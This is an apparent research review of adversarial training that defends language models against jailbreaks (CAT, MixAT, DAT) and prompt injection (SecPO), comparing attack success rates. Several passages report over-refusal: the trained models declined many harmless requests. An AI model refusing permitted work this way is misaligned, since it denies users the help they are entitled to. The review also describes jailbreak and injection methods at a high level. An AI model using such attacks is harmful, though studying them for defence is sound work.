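Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, trained language models on shifted embeddings. Their method, CAT, adds a separate vector δᵢ to the embedding E(vᵢ) of each token in a harmful request:

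E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every i

The paper sets ε relative to the average length of the model's token embeddings. ε was 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B. For two smaller models, Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini, the text gives 0.1 but the table of settings gives 0.3.

Each training example pairs a harmful request x with a harmful answer ŷ and a safe answer y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." Ten gradient steps look for the δ that makes ŷ most likely. Apart from weights on the terms, training then minimises

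−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(b | a)

The first term makes the refusal more likely, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third uses a harmless prompt a and its answer b to discourage the model from refusing everything. The researchers also put cut-offs on the first two terms, because the second can fall without limit and would otherwise dominate.

CAT takes little compute because gradient steps can move an embedding directly, whereas a search over text must test many candidate token sequences. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on text attacks, needs 2,570 forward and backward passes to produce one adversarial example, and CAT needs 20. According to the paper, a full training run took about 166 million passes with R2D2 and 234,000 with CAT. R2D2's total was higher partly because it used more training steps and larger batches.

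### How far away the next token is

Xhonneux and colleagues do not report distances between token embeddings, so the figures here are calculated for two embeddings of average length, with that length as the unit of distance. A ball of radius 0.05 around one embedding reaches the other only if the angle between them is less than 2.9 degrees. The limit is 4.3 degrees at radius 0.075 and 17 degrees at radius 0.3. Two embeddings at right angles are 1.41 apart, which is 28 times the radius of 0.05. Even if an attacker shifts every token of a 20-token prompt by 0.05, the combined ℓ2 distance is only 0.22, less than a sixth of the distance from replacing one token with another whose embedding is at right angles to it.

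*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures the distances between token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small language model with 30,522 tokens. The median ℓ∞ distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106, and the smallest is 0.030. The paper studies perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002, so even the closest pair of tokens is 15 times as far apart as the largest perturbation. A certificate at these radii therefore does not cover replacing one word with another, and the paper states that it is concerned with continuous perturbations. These distances are not directly comparable with CAT's radii, which use a different norm and apply to much larger models.

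Some text attacks also add tokens, which CAT's perturbations cannot do at any radius. If an attack appends a suffix, the natural measure of its size is the suffix's length in tokens. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical and practical evidence that training on suffixes of one length can protect against quadratically longer ones.

### Protection that carried over to text

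Robustness to embedding shifts therefore does not guarantee robustness to suffixes, or to word replacements that fall outside the ball. Any protection against them has to come from how the model generalises. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this on 40 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. GCG is a suffix attack, while AutoDAN and PAIR produce more varied jailbreak prompts. The table gives attack success rates before and after CAT.

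| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Llama2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

CAT made all five models more robust to GCG, although GCG adds tokens and CAT does not. Its effect on robustness to PAIR varied, with no improvement on Phi-3-mini and little on Mistral-7B.

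The embedding attacks were essential to the gain. Fine-tuning Gemma-2B with CAPO, a variant of CAT that uses a different loss and no harmless data, lowered GCG's success rate by 52.5 percentage points. Without the embedding attacks, the same training lowered it by only 2.5 points. Gradient masking does not seem to explain the result, since embedding attacks with no size limit still broke every model. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but their p-value (0.0075) implies that they compared only four models.

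A single-step version of CAPO lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma-2B by 62.5 points, so it did at least as well as the ten-step version. The only attack used to test it was GCG, which might not reveal catastrophic overfitting to single-step embedding attacks.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, applied CAT at radius 0.05 to six models and found broader protection. On 100 harmful requests, GCG's success rates fell from 11–85% to 3–24%, and PAIR's fell from 21–64% to 4–15%. But the models also became less useful. On ordinary prompts, Mistral-7B's win rate against a fixed reference model fell from 91% to 16%. Some of the apparent robustness may come from refusing more often, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

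### Attacks that rephrase the request

*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) tested CAT against a wider set of attacks. On Llama3-8B, CAT lowered the success rate of GCG from 47.5% to 7.5% and that of human-written jailbreaks from 82.5% to 5%. It did not lower the success rates of two attacks that rephrase the request. TAP stayed at 47.5%, and PAIR rose from 67.5% to 70%.

Their own method, MixAT, trains on both kinds of change. In about half of the training batches, it first replaces the harmful request with a paraphrase and then shifts the paraphrase's embeddings. The radius is 0.075, as in CAT for Zephyr-7B, but it is measured from the paraphrase rather than the original request. The table gives the share of 40 HarmBench requests that led to a harmful answer in at least one test, counting the unmodified request as a test.

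| Model | No defence | CAT | Paraphrases only | MixAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15% |
| Llama3-8B | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 25% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 100% | 82.5% | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 95% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

With 40 requests, individual figures are uncertain. When Dékány and colleagues repeated the attacks on one CAT model, the combined success rate was 70%, 40% and 55%. For MixAT it was 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%, so even the lowest CAT rate was more than twice the highest MixAT rate. The difference also held on 240 requests when GCG was left out of the attacks, with rates of 56.2% for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT.

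MixAT protected Llama3-8B less well than CAT against GCG, which succeeded on 22.5% of requests with MixAT and 7.5% with CAT. Adding some GCG examples to MixAT's training lowered the 22.5% to 2.5% but made training take almost eight times as long. Both methods also made the model refuse many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The original Llama3-8B answered 98% of these, the CAT version 48% and the MixAT version 40%.

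### Radius or direction

CAT may fail against rephrasing because its radius is too small, in which case training with larger shifts in the same directions should help. Or its shifts may be in the wrong directions. A paraphrase changes many tokens together and often changes their number, while CAT's search follows whatever direction makes one harmful answer more likely, whether or not any text lies in that direction. If the directions are the problem, a larger radius would help little, because the search would still rarely move towards a paraphrase.

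#### Changing the radius

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, come closest to testing the effect of the radius. They trained with CAT but set ε to infinity. An attack called Inpainting, which produces natural-language prompts, still succeeded on 88% of 100 requests on Llama3-8B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 98% and 99% on the undefended models. Removing the limit on the radius was evidently not enough to stop the attack. However, the fixed number of attack steps still limited the size of the shifts in training, and they did not compare different radii.

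Some of their results are consistent with the radius having an effect. On Llama3-8B, PAIR's success rate fell from 30% to 13%, whereas Dékány and colleagues had found no improvement with a limited radius. The two teams used different requests, judges and versions of the CAT loss, so the radius may not explain the difference.

Fu and Wang give a theoretical argument for larger radii. They study simplified transformers that solve linear regression problems, and prove an upper bound on the error under attack that contains the factor

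(Σᵢ σᵢ⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix and σ_min is the smallest of them. For a given embedding matrix, the bound falls as the training radius ε grows. But the inputs in this theory are vectors of real numbers that an attacker can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so the theorem does not address jumps between tokens. Fu and Wang also kept ε at 0.05 in all their experiments on language models, which therefore did not test the predicted effect of the radius.

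The experiments of Xhonneux and colleagues do not settle the matter either. According to their main text, larger radii gave more robustness and less utility, but their appendix describes the opposite trend. Their choice of loss may also have mattered more than the radius. They list a radius of 0.3 for Phi-3-mini trained with CAT and 0.05 for Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO, yet the PAIR attack succeeded on 40% of requests against the CAT version and on none against the CAPO version.

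A large enough perturbation to an image changes its correct label, which limits how large a perturbation a model should resist. This limit does not apply to jailbreaks because, as Hu and colleagues point out, the model should withhold harmful content whatever the prompt. But CAT also trains the model to give a fixed refusal. If a large perturbation turns a harmful request into something close to a harmless one, the model learns to refuse harmless requests too.

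#### Changing the prompt at the centre

In an ablation, Dékány and colleagues kept the radius fixed and changed the prompts. With a short training schedule on Zephyr-7B, at least one attack succeeded on 75% of requests when training shifted only the original prompts, on 22.5% when 10% of the batches used paraphrases, and on 15% when half of them did. The size of the radius therefore cannot fully explain CAT's failures.

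When the model was trained on paraphrases without embedding shifts, GCG still succeeded on 55% of requests and jailbreaks written by people on 57.5%. When it was trained on paraphrases and embedding shifts in separate batches, the attacks had a combined success rate of 22.5%. This is only three requests worse than MixAT, so it is unclear how much shifting the embeddings of the paraphrases themselves adds.

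Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with their method, DAT, which applies CAT to varied prompts written by a diffusion language model. The table gives attack success rates on Llama3-8B. The BoN attack uses random variations of the prompt. The last column also counts repeated plain requests.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | BoN | Inpainting | At least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
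| CAT, no limit on radius | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Varied prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Training on varied prompts and training on embedding shifts protect against different attacks, and DAT keeps most of the benefit of each. Its improvement against Inpainting is weaker evidence of general robustness than it looks, because DAT's training prompts come from the same method as that attack.

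The choice of prompts mattered as well as their number. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 most effective generated prompts for each request and another on the 16 least effective, then compared the models at settings where both answered harmless requests at the same rate. Inpainting failed on 78% of requests against the model trained on the most effective prompts and on 39% against the other. Extra text therefore helps much more when it resembles prompts that work as attacks.

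#### A more direct test

All these experiments change both the training text and the direction of the perturbation. A cleaner test would use word replacements that keep the number of tokens the same. A researcher could move in a straight line from the original embeddings towards those of a successful replacement and record where the model first gives a harmful answer. If the first harmful answer occurs outside the training ball, the radius was too small in that direction. If it occurs inside, the training search missed a harmful shift within the permitted range.

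The researcher could then train two models with shifts of equal length, one in directions chosen by the gradient and the other in directions that lead to other tokens. If both models resist new replacements equally well, direction matters little. If only the second model does, the directions used in CAT are the problem. Repeating this at several radii would show the effect of size. The models should also answer harmless requests at the same rate, since a model that refuses more could appear more robust.

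### Training on text attacks directly

Training on text avoids the difference between embeddings and tokens, but how well it works still depends on how strong the training attacks are. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or website that an AI agent reads. An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, trained on fixed injected texts. Attacks of that kind succeeded against it in fewer than 10% of cases, but the strongest adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 95%.

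Chen and colleagues instead trained on injected texts that an automated search had optimised against the model. This lowered the success rates of three adaptive attacks by factors of 1.5 to 14.5. When they also used a new loss, the highest success rate among three adaptive attacks was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign.
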